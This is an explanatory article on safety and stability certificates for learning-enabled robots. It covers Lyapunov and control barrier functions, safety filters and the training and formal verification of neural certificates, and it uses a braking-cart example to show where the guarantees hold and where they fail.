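# Safety and stability certificates for learning-enabled robots: what they guarantee in deployment and what they cannot

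## What a certificate is and what it proves about a robot

A safety or stability certificate is a function of a robot's state. If the function has the required properties, a safety certificate proves that no motion the robot can make leaves a set of safe states, and a stability certificate proves that every motion settles at a goal. The oldest kind, the Lyapunov function, goes back more than a century. For most of that time engineers built certificates by hand, one system at a time. In the last decade researchers have begun to represent them as neural networks and fit them to data, often together with the controller whose behaviour they certify. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys this work and lists applications that include a walking robot with uncertain physical parameters, a quadrotor flying through the turbulence of propeller wash, and decentralised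 control of more than 1,000 agents at once.

A thousand successful test runs show only what a robot did from a thousand starting states, and a neural controller can behave quite differently from the next starting state. With a certificate, we check an inequality at each state instead of studying whole motions. If the inequality holds at every state in a region, it covers all the motions in that region, including those that nobody has simulated.

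### State, command, model and controller

The state of a robot, written x, is the list of numbers that fixes what happens next once the commands are known. For a pendulum it is an angle and an angular velocity; a common model of a quadrotor has ten entries. The command, u, is whatever the controller can set: a motor torque, a wheel force, a steering angle. The equations of motion give the rate of change of the state (the dot denotes a rate of change in time):

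ẋ = f(x, u)

A feedback controller π is a rule that turns the current state into a command, u = π(x). Substituting it into the dynamics gives the closed-loop system ẋ = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input. The starting state therefore determines the whole future, provided f and π are Lipschitz continuous. This means that a small change of state changes their output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. In many robots the command enters linearly, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, because forces and torques add up. These systems are called control-affine, and the safety filter described below depends on this property.

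A cart that must stop before a wall will serve as the example throughout. Its state is the distance d to the wall, in metres, and its speed v towards the wall, in metres per second. The cart never reverses, so v ≥ 0. The command u is its acceleration, negative when it brakes, and the brakes can produce a deceleration of at most a. The equations of motion are

ḋ = −v,  v̇ = u.

### Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics

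A Lyapunov function V works like an energy. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every motion:

V(goal) = 0,  V(x) > 0 at every other state,  V̇(x) < 0 at every other state.

By the chain rule, V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)), where ∇V is the gradient of V. We can therefore check the last condition at any single state using the controller and the equations of motion, without simulation.

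The proof has two steps. First, V cannot rise, so a robot that starts where V is at most some number β stays where V is at most β, and choosing a small β keeps the robot near the goal. Second, V keeps falling but cannot fall below zero, so it approaches zero, a value it takes only at the goal. If V̇ is never positive but may be zero away from the goal, only the first step holds, so the robot stays near the goal but may never come to rest there.

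In practice the conditions hold only on a bounded domain, and the proof does not cover a motion that leaves it. The region of attraction that one can claim is therefore a set {V ≤ β} that fits entirely inside the domain, and this set is often much smaller than the domain.

A fixed goal is the wrong specification for a drone that has to follow a moving reference. Here engineers use a contraction metric, a matrix M(x), symmetric and positive definite, that defines a distance which varies with the state. Take two motions separated by a very small gap δx and measure the squared gap as δxᵀM(x)δx. Write A and B for the derivatives of f with respect to state and command, and K for the derivative of the controller with respect to state. The condition, for some rate λ > 0, is

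Ṁ + M(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀM + 2λM ≺ 0,

where "≺ 0" means that the matrix is negative definite. The first three terms are exactly what appears when one differentiates the squared gap in time, so the inequality forces the squared gap to shrink at a rate of at least 2λ and the gap itself at a rate of at least λ. Any two motions can be joined by a chain of such small gaps, and hence they converge. For a reference motion x*(t) that the robot could physically follow, the result is

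‖x(t) − x*(t)‖ ≤ R e^(−λt) ‖x(0) − x*(0)‖.

The constant R ≥ 1 allows for a temporary overshoot, and its size depends on how unevenly M stretches different directions.

### Barrier functions

Convergence to a goal is not yet safety. A robot can swing a long way out, through a wall if there is one, before it comes back. A barrier function h addresses this directly. Its sign marks the safe set, the states with h(x) ≥ 0, and a condition on its rate of change proves that the robot cannot leave that set. (Dawson, Gao and Fan use the opposite sign, with h ≤ 0 safe; their inequalities are the ones below turned round.)

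*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s. A motion can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary, where h = 0. If ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary state, h is not decreasing there, so the set is invariant, meaning that a motion that starts inside stays inside. The theorem requires the gradient of h to be non-zero on the boundary.

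Nagumo's condition concerns only the boundary and gives a controller no guidance on the way there. In the 2000s researchers verifying hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches) introduced barrier certificates, which imposed ḣ ≥ 0 throughout. That is safe but far too strict, since it forbids the robot ever to use up any of its margin. The modern condition lies between these two:

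ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0, measured per second. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly; close to it, only slowly; on it, not at all. With the linear choice the proof takes one line. The quantity e^(γt)h has the derivative e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which the condition makes non-negative, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) ≥ 0.

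The margin can shrink towards zero but cannot pass it.

Given a Lyapunov function V, the function h = β − V is a barrier function for the set {V ≤ β}. The converse fails because a barrier function allows the robot to move anywhere in the safe set.

### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

So far the controller has been fixed. A control barrier function (CBF) leaves it open and requires only that, at each state, some allowed command satisfies the barrier condition:

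max over allowed u of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Any Lipschitz controller whose commands satisfy the inequality keeps the robot in the safe set. Ames and colleagues also give a converse for safe sets that are closed and bounded and meet the gradient condition. If some controller keeps the robot inside such a set, then h is a CBF on it for a suitable α. Under these assumptions, the CBF condition is therefore no stricter than safety requires.

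This leads to a practical device, the safety filter. Some other controller, perhaps a neural network trained purely for performance, proposes a command u_nom. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over allowed u,
subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x).

If the proposed command already satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the nearest command that does. Because the dynamics are control-affine, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve very fast. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) report that controllers of this general form, built on Lyapunov conditions, had already run on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars at 200 to 1,000 updates per second. The formulation has hardly changed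 since. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the same filter and notes that choosing a linear α affects only the constraint as implemented, while its results hold for any admissible α.

The same 2016 paper applies the idea to adaptive cruise control. The hard constraint is a time gap of 1.8 seconds to the car ahead, so h is the distance minus 1.8 times the speed. The goal of travelling at a set speed is a Lyapunov condition that the program may relax for a penalty. In simulation, the car held its desired speed of 22 m/s except when it had to slow to the speed of the car ahead. It also exceeded the comfort limits on acceleration, because the first version did not bound the wheel force. The paper therefore adds a second barrier function that accounts for the available braking, and the cart needs a similar one.

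### The braking cart

The cart's distance to the wall, h = d, is the obvious certificate, but it does not work. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the command, so no command can affect whether the inequality holds at that instant. Distance also ignores speed, and a cart 10 centimetres from the wall at high speed will crash even though it has not done so yet.

A general recipe in the 2019 paper repairs this. Choose an evasive manoeuvre, and give each state the worst value that the quantity of interest will reach if the robot starts the manoeuvre now. For the cart the manoeuvre is full braking, which brings it to rest after v²/(2a) metres. The closest it gets to the wall is therefore

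h(d, v) = d − v²/(2a).

Ames and colleagues use a function of the same form for lane keeping. It takes the distance left to the edge of the lane and subtracts the square of the sideways speed divided by twice the maximum sideways acceleration.

With a = 4 m/s² and v = 2 m/s, the cart needs 4/8 = 0.5 m to stop. At a distance of 1 m, h is 0.5 m. At 0.3 m, h is −0.2 m, so the state is outside the safe set even though the cart has not hit anything.

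To obtain the filter's rule, differentiate h along the motion:

ḣ = ḋ − (v/a)v̇ = −v − vu/a.

The barrier condition ḣ ≥ −γh becomes −v − vu/a ≥ −γh. Dividing by v, which is positive while the cart moves, and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

With one command and one constraint, the quadratic program returns the smaller of the proposed acceleration and this limit. Suppose γ = 2 per second, the cart is moving at 2 m/s, and the performance controller proposes accelerating at 1 m/s².

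| Distance d (m) | Margin h (m) | Limit on u (m/s²) | Command sent (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | −4 | −4 |

At 1 m, the cart must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. At 0.5 m, it must brake at full force, which is exactly enough to stop it in time. Full braking, u = −a, satisfies the rule at every moving state with h ≥ 0, because γh/v is then non-negative. This makes h a control barrier function on the safe set. The older requirement, ḣ ≥ 0 throughout, would give u ≤ −a at every distance, so a moving cart would have to brake at full force even a kilometre from the wall.

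The constant γ sets how early the cart starts braking, and a larger γ leaves more of the braking until later. At 1 m, γ = 4 would let the cart coast, while γ = 1 would require 3 m/s² of braking. The proof holds for both values.

### Training a certificate

The cart's physics is simple enough that its certificate fits on one line. For a walking robot or a quadrotor, people usually can't write down a suitable function, and the older numerical methods for finding one soon reach their limits. The best known, sum-of-squares programming, uses convex optimisation to search among polynomials. It applies only to polynomial equations of motion, the computation it needs grows steeply with the degree of the polynomials, and the problem is no longer convex when the search is for a certificate and a controller together.

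Neural networks offer a richer family of functions. Danil Prokhorov proposed using one to find Lyapunov functions in 1994, and Gursel Serpen framed the task as an optimisation problem in 2005, but neither demonstrated a learned certificate. Demonstrations on systems with two or three state variables came in 2008. Little work followed until 2018, when Spencer Richards, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause used a network to estimate the region of attraction of a given controller for a simulated pendulum.

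Chang, Roohi and Gao took the next step in work that they presented in 2019 and posted in 2020 as *Neural Lyapunov Control*: they trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together. With the goal at x = 0, they draw N states x₁, …, x_N from the domain and minimise what they call the empirical Lyapunov risk:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

Each term of the loss penalises one violated condition. The first is positive where V is negative, the second where V rises along the motion, and the third when V is not zero at the goal. Training needs no human labels, because V̇ is calculated from the equations of motion and the error is the amount by which the inequality is violated. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of the network V and the controller's parameters together. If V rises at a sampled state, training can reshape V there or change the command so that V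 decreases. The network has to be smooth (theirs uses tanh) because V̇ contains its gradient.

Every true Lyapunov function has zero loss, but so does a network that outputs zero everywhere, which proves nothing about stability. Even with that case excluded, the loss covers only the sampled states, and Dawson and colleagues call a loss of zero statistical evidence at most. Chang, Roohi and Gao therefore alternate training with a program that searches the whole domain for violations and adds those it finds to the training set. The next section covers that search. They also add a term to the loss that rewards a larger region of attraction.

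On simulated robots, joint training produced regions of attraction reported to be three to six times larger than those of the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard controller for a system linearised around its goal and the starting point for training. For the pendulum, the learned Lyapunov function was proved valid out to a radius of 6 in the state space, while the sum-of-squares method gave an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. The learned controllers were almost always linear functions of the state. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) went further and used neural networks for the controller, the Lyapunov function and the model of the robot's motion.

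Barrier functions need a slightly different loss, because the designer has to label sampled states as safe or unsafe. The loss penalises h where it is negative at a safe state, where it is positive at an unsafe one, and where no allowed command satisfies the barrier condition. Dawson and colleagues train a barrier function for a satellite that must stay neither too close to a target nor too far from it, using 100,000 sampled states and a network with two hidden layers. For tracking, *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric* (2020) trains a contraction metric alongside the controller.

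Sampling states and minimising the violation is still the usual approach, according to *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which also uses it. Proofs can now accompany training at a larger scale. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) obtain a controller, a contraction metric and a verified region for a ten-state quadrotor model in under ten minutes of training, excluding compilation time.

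### The guarantee as a conditional

All these proofs have the same form, and the cart example illustrates where each premise is used. The proof that h(t) ≥ 0 requires that the cart start inside the safe set and that the barrier inequality hold at every state the cart can reach. The calculation of ḣ assumes that ḋ = −v, that v̇ = u, and that the maximum deceleration is a. The proof also assumes that the filter computes its limit from the true values of d and v, and that the cart carries out the resulting u at the moment for which the filter computed it. Even then, h ≥ 0 means only that the cart can stop before the wall, and whether that amounts to safety depends on what else is in the room.

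The literature is open about the premise concerning the model. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) lists known dynamics among its assumptions, and *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) describes precise knowledge of the dynamics as the typical assumption in the field. Written out in full, the guarantee for a robot that starts in its safe set is this:

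The robot is safe if the certificate's inequality holds at every state of the region, the model matches the robot's motion, the controller receives the true state, the actuators carry out each command in full and on time, and the safe set excludes every harm that matters.

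## From a trained network to a proof

A training loss of zero does not prove that the condition holds at untested states, because the loss is computed only at the samples. Even a large set of samples can be sparse. The satellite example from Dawson, Gao and Fan has six state variables, so its 100,000 training samples, if arranged in a grid, would give fewer than seven points along each axis. If the condition fails only in a small region between the samples, the loss is still zero, but the satellite has no certificate in that region.

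Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write out what a proof for a control barrier function has to establish. With a linear α, it is a statement in two parts:

at every state that the designer labels safe: h(x) < 0, or max over allowed u of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + γh(x) ≥ 0;
at every state that the designer labels unsafe: h(x) < 0.

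Because of the "or", the barrier condition has to hold only in the safe set, which is all the proof requires. The maximum over u is easy to compute because the expression is linear in u and therefore peaks at a corner of the set of allowed commands. For the cart, the corners are full braking and full acceleration.

A verifier is a program that decides such statements. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard terms for judging one. A verifier is sound if everything it passes is true, and complete if it passes everything that is true. Testing a certificate at random states is complete, because it never rejects a valid certificate, but not sound.

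### Bounds from sampled runs

A statistical test is the least demanding way to check the condition beyond the training samples. It draws new states or runs, counts the violations, and bounds the probability that the next draw violates the condition. This requires data and a way to evaluate the condition, but no equations of motion if the rate of change of the robot's state can be measured. "Verified" then means that violations are rare, with a stated confidence, among states or runs drawn in the same way as the test data.

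Boffi, Tu and colleagues, in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, which they presented in 2020, worked out the theory for certificates learned from recorded motion alone. They draw n starting states at random, record the run from each, and look for a certificate that satisfies its condition with a margin m > 0 at every moment of all n runs. They define the error as the probability that a new run, started in the same random way, violates the condition at any moment. With high probability this error is at most of the order of

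k (log n)³ / (m² n),

plus a smaller term, where k is the effective number of adjustable parameters. Apart from the logarithm, doubling the data halves the bound. For a large network the formula is of little use, since k can run to tens of thousands and the bound is empty until n is far larger than k.

Their experiments therefore measure the error on fresh runs. In one, a simulated four-legged robot receives a random push, and a hand-tuned controller brings it back to a standing position. The team trained a Lyapunov function on 50,000 such runs and tested it on 10,000 others. A run counts as a violation if it breaks the certificate's condition, even if the robot does not fall. Across 30 trials, the median upper limit on the share of violating runs was 1.11%, at 99% confidence. When the team instead set aside a tenth of the training runs for the test, the limit was 1.99%. More testing lowers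 the limit slowly. Even 10,000 fresh runs without a violation would show only, at 99% confidence, that at most about 0.05% of runs violate the condition.

A condition that holds at 99% of sampled states can still fail at some point in far more than 1% of runs, because each run passes through many states. Each run of the four-legged robot has 199 steps to check. If every step had an independent 1% chance of a violation, only 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 13.5%, of the runs would be free of violations.

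In practice, violations are not independent, and how they cluster can raise or lower the share of runs that contain one. Suppose the cart's region covers distances of 0 to 3 m from the wall, and a learned barrier function violates its condition between 1.00 and 1.03 m at every speed. The condition then holds at 99% of the states, but every cart that starts 2 m away and stops half a metre from the wall crosses the band, so none of these runs satisfies the condition throughout. If the violating 1% lay instead in a corner of the region that the cart rarely visits, almost every run would pass. Only the inference from runs to states is safe. If at most 1% of equally long runs contain a violation, then at most 1% of the states visited in those runs violate the condition.

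Boffi and colleagues also convert their probabilistic result into a non-probabilistic one. If neighbouring motions of the system stay close together, a small enough error implies that the Lyapunov function decreases everywhere in a slightly smaller region, except in a ball around the goal. In the simplest case, the radius of that ball shrinks as (k/n)^(1/(2p)), where p is the number of state variables. Halving the radius therefore takes 2^(2p) times as many runs, which is 256 times as many for four state variables and about 17 million times as many for twelve. All these results assume that the robot's starting states in deployment follow the same distribution as those in the data. The section on distribution shift discusses this assumption, along with conformal prediction.

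### Lipschitz bounds on a grid

Ruling out violations entirely requires a bound on how fast the condition can change between tested states. Let c(x) be the amount by which the inequality is satisfied at x, which is ḣ + γh for a barrier function with a fixed controller. If c has Lipschitz constant L, it can fall by at most Lr within a distance r. A grid with spacing 2r over the region puts every state within r of a grid point. If c is at least Lr at every grid point, it is therefore non-negative throughout the region.

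The inputs to the grid check are the condition c, its Lipschitz constant L and the region. "Verified" means that the condition is proved to hold at every state in the region, not just with high probability. A grid point where c is negative is a counterexample. If c is positive but smaller than Lr at a grid point, where r is the largest distance from any state in the region to its nearest grid point, the check is inconclusive there, and a finer grid may settle it.

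The difficulty is the number of points, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With a Lipschitz constant of 10 and a margin of 0.1, the radius r is 0.1/10 = 0.01, so the points are 0.02 apart. A region 2 units wide along each axis then needs 100 points per axis. Four state variables require 100⁴ = 10⁸ points, and twelve require 10²⁴. At a billion checks per second, the four-variable grid takes a tenth of a second and the twelve-variable grid about 32 million years.

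Even this count is low, because it measures distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate. If L refers to ordinary straight-line distance, the corner of a cell is farther from its centre, so the grid needs 16 times as many points in four dimensions and about 3 million times as many in twelve. Halving the margin by which a certificate satisfies its condition, from 0.1 to 0.05, also doubles the number of points needed per axis, which multiplies the total by 16 in four dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

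L is hard to obtain. It must cover the whole condition, which multiplies the network's gradient by the equations of motion, and Dawson and colleagues warn that estimates of it can be very loose. Some researchers reduce the number of points with adaptive grids, which are fine only where the margin is small. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks with known bounds on their higher derivatives, so the verifier can use the slope at the centre of a cell as well as the value there. The remaining error then comes only from curvature and grows with the square of the distance from the centre. If the second derivative is at most 10, this error stays below 0.1 out to a distance of 0.14 instead of 0.01. Each cell takes slightly more computation, but the verifier needs far fewer cells.

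### Exact solvers

Another approach is to have a solver search for a state that violates the condition. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether any values satisfy a logical formula, which can involve real numbers. The solver takes the negated condition, with the network and the equations of motion written out. If it proves that no state satisfies the negation, the certificate is valid throughout the region. Otherwise it returns a state as a counterexample. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao used an SMT solver called dReal to search for violations. Because dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, a state it reports may only come close to violating the condition, but if it reports no violation, none exists in the region.

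Mixed-integer programming applies when the network uses ReLU neurons, which output max(0, y). Each neuron is either off or on, and once these settings are fixed, the whole network is linear. The solver represents each setting by a variable that is 0 or 1 and searches all combinations for the worst state. The equations of motion must also be piecewise linear. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so these networks are mostly used for systems that move in discrete time steps, where the condition compares V at one step with V at the next and needs no gradient.

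Sixteen neurons, each either on or off, have 65,536 possible combinations of states, and thirty have more than a billion. Mixed-integer and SMT solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but Dawson and colleagues note that the computation both methods need typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In their 2022 survey, the mixed-integer method for certificates had been demonstrated on networks of 16 neurons and the SMT method on networks of up to 30. They knew of no effective way to verify a certificate with more than about 100 neurons. These figures are now largely out of date.

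### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Most of the progress since then has come from using bounds instead of exact calculations. A verifier can prove that an expression is positive by showing that a simpler expression, which is never larger, is positive. The most widely used program of this kind is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply it to control.

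The program takes a box of states and a computation graph, which is the whole condition (dynamics, controller, certificate and gradient) broken into elementary steps such as additions, products and ReLUs. It encloses each step between two linear functions that are valid on the box. For a ReLU whose input y ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line is αy for any slope α between 0 and 1. Working backwards through the graph, the program combines these lines into one linear function that lies below the full expression F everywhere on the box:

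F(x) ≥ a·x + b.

The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner and takes one line to calculate. If it is positive, F is positive on the whole box, and the program discards the box. If not, the program cuts the box in two and tries again, because F is closer to linear on a smaller box. This method is called branch-and-bound.

The cart is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that training has produced a controller that brakes in proportion to speed, u = −2v. With a = 4 and γ = 2 as before, the barrier condition ḣ + γh ≥ 0 becomes

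F(d, v) = 2d − v + v²/4 ≥ 0.

Suppose the condition has to be checked on the box of distances from 0.6 to 3 m and speeds from 0 to 2 m/s. The crudest method, interval arithmetic, uses the worst value of each term separately. This gives a lower bound of 1.2 − 2 + 0 = −0.8, which doesn't settle whether the condition holds. The bound is loose because −v is lowest at v = 2 and v²/4 is lowest at v = 0. A linear bound is tighter because it uses the same v in both terms. The curve v² lies at or above its tangent at v = 1, which is 2v − 1, so F ≥ 2d − v/2 − 0.25. The minimum of this bound is −0.05, which is still slightly too low to prove the condition. Splitting the box at v = 1 and drawing a new tangent at the middle of each half raises the minimum to 0.39 for the slow half and 0.14 for the fast half, so the condition holds on the whole box. Interval arithmetic with repeated halving would have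 needed six pieces.

α,β-CROWN handles tens of thousands of such boxes at once on a graphics processor. It can choose which axis to cut by multiplying each coefficient of the linear bound by the width of the box along that axis and taking the largest product. Before any of this, it searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, because finding one ends the job quickly. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Verified" means that the linear bounds prove the condition on every remaining piece, and "falsified" comes with a state that violates it. "Unknown" means that time ran out, by default after 360 seconds, and says nothing about whether the certificate is valid.

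A verifier can return "unknown" for a valid certificate. Under full braking, the cart's barrier function has ḣ = 0, so its condition reduces to γh ≥ 0 and holds with no slack on the boundary of the safe set. Any box that straddles this boundary contains states with h > 0 and states with h < 0. Neither half of the "or" is true across the whole box, and splitting it always leaves some smaller boxes that straddle the boundary too. One remedy is to design h for weaker brakes than the cart has. If the formula for h uses 3.5 m/s² and the cart can brake at 4 m/s², full braking gives ḣ = v/7, which is positive whenever the cart moves. The difficulty then remains only at the point where the cart stands at the wall.

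For continuous-time systems, the verifier must bound the network's gradient as well as its output. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers for barrier functions handled only ReLU networks, whose gradients are easy to calculate. Vertovec and colleagues extended the method to smooth networks, such as tanh networks. The gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, so they use McCormick relaxation, which bounds each product of two uncertain numbers between planes. They report that the method verifies larger networks than SMT solvers can.

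Branch-and-bound takes less work than the grid because it cuts finely only where the margin is thin. In the worst case, it must still cut along every axis, so the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of axes, as it does for the grid. With twelve axes, a single cut along each already makes 4,096 boxes.

### Network sizes and running times

*Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) includes a direct comparison. The program it describes, also called Hyperlyve, verifies a Lyapunov function V that is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Each neuron switches on across a flat boundary, and these boundaries divide the state space into flat-sided pieces on which V is linear. To check that V is positive, the program only needs to evaluate it at the corners of the pieces. To check that V decreases, the program takes the gradient of V, which is constant on each piece,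 and searches the piece for the state where V̇, the rate of change of V, is largest.

The times compared below are in seconds, measured on a machine with a 64-core processor and an A100 graphics card, with a limit of two hours per network.

| Test system | State variables | Neurons | Linear pieces | Hyperlyve (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic decay, valid V | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
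| Cubic decay, valid V | 6 | 12 | 64 | 5.5 | 29.2 |
| Cubic decay, valid V | 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 115 | 740 |
| Oscillator, valid V | 2 | 10 | 55 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| Coupled oscillators, invalid V | 4 | 50 | 14,474 | 390 | no result |
| Coupled oscillators, invalid V | 4 | 80 | 1,021,050 | 1,426 | 1,458 |
| Coupled oscillators, valid V | 4 | 80 | 876,655 | 1,519 | no result |

Hyperlyve was faster in every case, though in one by only 2%. On the 50-neuron network, α,β-CROWN examined 136 million boxes in the last part of the region without reaching a decision, while Hyperlyve found three counterexamples in six and a half minutes.

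A "verified" result from Hyperlyve is weaker, however, than one from α,β-CROWN, whose linear bounds cover every state in the box. Wayment and colleagues call their procedure sound and complete, which is mathematically true provided that the program finds the largest V̇ on each piece. It searches for this maximum with a global optimiser that samples the piece and climbs from the most promising samples. The optimiser is certain to find the maximum only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so with a finite number it could miss a narrow peak. A counterexample from Hyperlyve can be confirmed by evaluating the condition at that state. Wayment and colleagues plan to replace the optimiser with a formal method.

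The test systems are also easier to verify than robots. None of them includes a neural controller, and the ten-dimensional one consists of ten independent equations, ẋᵢ = −xᵢ³. Even so, going from nine state variables to ten raised the verification time from 38 to 115 seconds for Hyperlyve and from 313 to 740 seconds for α,β-CROWN.

This is an advance from 30 neurons in 2022 to 80, which is still a small network. But size does not seem to be the only thing that matters. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov obtained a verified region for a ten-state quadrotor model by building the bounds into training, so that the certificate was easy to verify from the start.

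### Counterexamples as training data

When verification fails, the violating state shows where the certificate needs work. Most methods add it to the training set, as Chang, Roohi and Gao did, and continue training from the current weights. They repeat this until the verifier proves that no violation is left. Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Hyperlyve returns at least one counterexample for each linear piece that fails, so training receives violations from all over the region at once instead of one at a time.

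The loop may never end, because fixing one violation can create another. Li and colleagues report that the loop usually needs a carefully chosen starting point, and that the final network may still be hard to verify. A network can satisfy its condition everywhere and still curve so sharply that its linear bounds stay loose until the boxes are tiny.

Certified training addresses this problem by computing the loss from the verifier's own bound. The method divides the region into boxes and calculates, for each box, a lower bound F̲ on the condition, which should be positive. The loss is the average of max(0, −F̲) over the boxes. The bounds are calculated with ordinary matrix operations, so gradient descent can adjust the network's weights to raise them. During training, the method splits any box whose bound does not become positive. The loss can still include counterexamples as an additional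 safeguard. For a model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, Li and colleagues report that certified training produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

A certificate network can still be useful when it cannot be proved correct. Dawson and colleagues point out that it can guide the training of a controller, and that a robot can check the certificate condition as it moves, as the section on runtime monitors describes.

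### What a complete proof leaves out

Even when a sound verifier returns "verified", the proof does not cover motion that leaves the box, and such motion can end in a collision. With the cart's proportional brake, u = −2v, the condition holds throughout the box of states with a distance of at least 0.6 m and a speed of at most 2 m/s. Suppose the cart starts at 0.6 m and 2 m/s, where h is 0.1 m and full braking would stop it in time. The proportional brake needs v/2 = 1 m to stop it, so the cart hits the wall at 0.8 m/s. It leaves the box as soon as it moves, and the condition fails once the distance drops below about 0.49 m.

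A proof therefore also has to show that motions stay where the condition was checked. One way is to check it on a box that contains the whole safe set. For Lyapunov functions, Li and colleagues add a second condition, that motion must not point out of the box wherever the claimed region of attraction touches one of its faces. Users of a verifier have to state this second condition themselves, and a result of "verified" for the first does not imply it.

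Stability proofs usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal as well, because V̇ is zero at the goal and the margin close to it is too small for any numerical bound. For a continuous-time system, Li and colleagues exclude a small set {V < c₁} around the goal from the check. They then prove that every motion from the larger set enters the small one in finite time and stays there, but not that the robot comes to rest. It could circle or tremble inside the small set indefinitely. Wayment and colleagues exclude a cube around the goal with 0.1% of the size of the region. Whether this matters depends on the task. Hovering within a millimetre of the target is good enough for most purposes, but an excluded set of the same relative size may be too large in a region a hundred metres wide.

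In discrete time, a small tolerance can replace the hole. One example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial requires the decrease condition to stay below 10⁻⁶ instead of zero. A V that rose by slightly less than 10⁻⁶ at every step would pass the simplest form of this test. The tolerance is also close to the limits of single precision, the format in which most neural networks run, where neighbouring numbers around 10 are about 10⁻⁶ apart.

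The proof concerns a function of real numbers, but the robot's computer rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. Szász and colleagues give the example that in double precision, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. A processor that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next. The network that runs on the robot is therefore a different function from the one that was verified. Calculating the proof with greater precision does not help, because the proof would still be about the real-number function.

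To show how large the difference can be, they built networks that detect the precision or order of the additions and behave differently in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested was misled. Earlier, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had shown that rounding could invalidate verified results, and that an attacker who can alter the weights can make a CROWN-family verifier return a wrong answer.

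Both papers concern networks that classify inputs, and the most severe failures required deliberate sabotage. In a certificate trained in good faith, rounding errors should normally be tiny compared with a margin of 0.1. They matter where the margin is close to zero, which for a barrier function is often at the boundary of the safe set. They also become a security problem when the weights come from a supplier the operator has no reason to trust. One fix is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound that the verifier can add to the required margin.

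## When the robot does not move as the model says

A verified certificate is a proof about the equations of motion that the engineer gave to the verifier. Suppose the cart's model has brakes that slow it at up to 4 m/s², but the real brakes are worn and deliver three quarters of every command. At 2 m/s, the modelled stopping distance is 0.5 m. The real cart slows at 3 m/s² and needs 2²/(2 × 3) = 0.67 m. If it begins full braking 0.5 m from the wall, which the certificate permits, it hits the wall at 1 m/s, even though the filter has solved its quadratic program correctly at every step.

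### The robust barrier condition

The usual remedy starts by writing the true motion as the nominal model f̂ plus an error ε:

ẋ = f̂(x, u) + ε(x, u).

The derivation here follows Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. By the chain rule, the barrier function changes along the true motion at the rate

ḣ = ∇h·f̂(x, u) + ∇h·ε(x, u).

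The controller can calculate only the first term. The second is worst when the error points straight down the slope of h, and it then equals −‖∇h‖‖ε‖. If we know that ‖ε‖ ≤ r, the error can therefore lower ḣ by at most ‖∇h‖r, and it is enough to demand that much extra from the model:

∇h·f̂(x, u) ≥ −γh(x) + ‖∇h(x)‖r.

Adding the worst error back gives ḣ ≥ −γh for the real robot, which is the original barrier condition, so the original proof applies again. For a Lyapunov function that should shrink at a rate c, the same argument leads to

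∇V·f̂(x, u) ≤ −cV(x) − ‖∇V(x)‖r,

and hence to V̇ ≤ −cV along the true motion.

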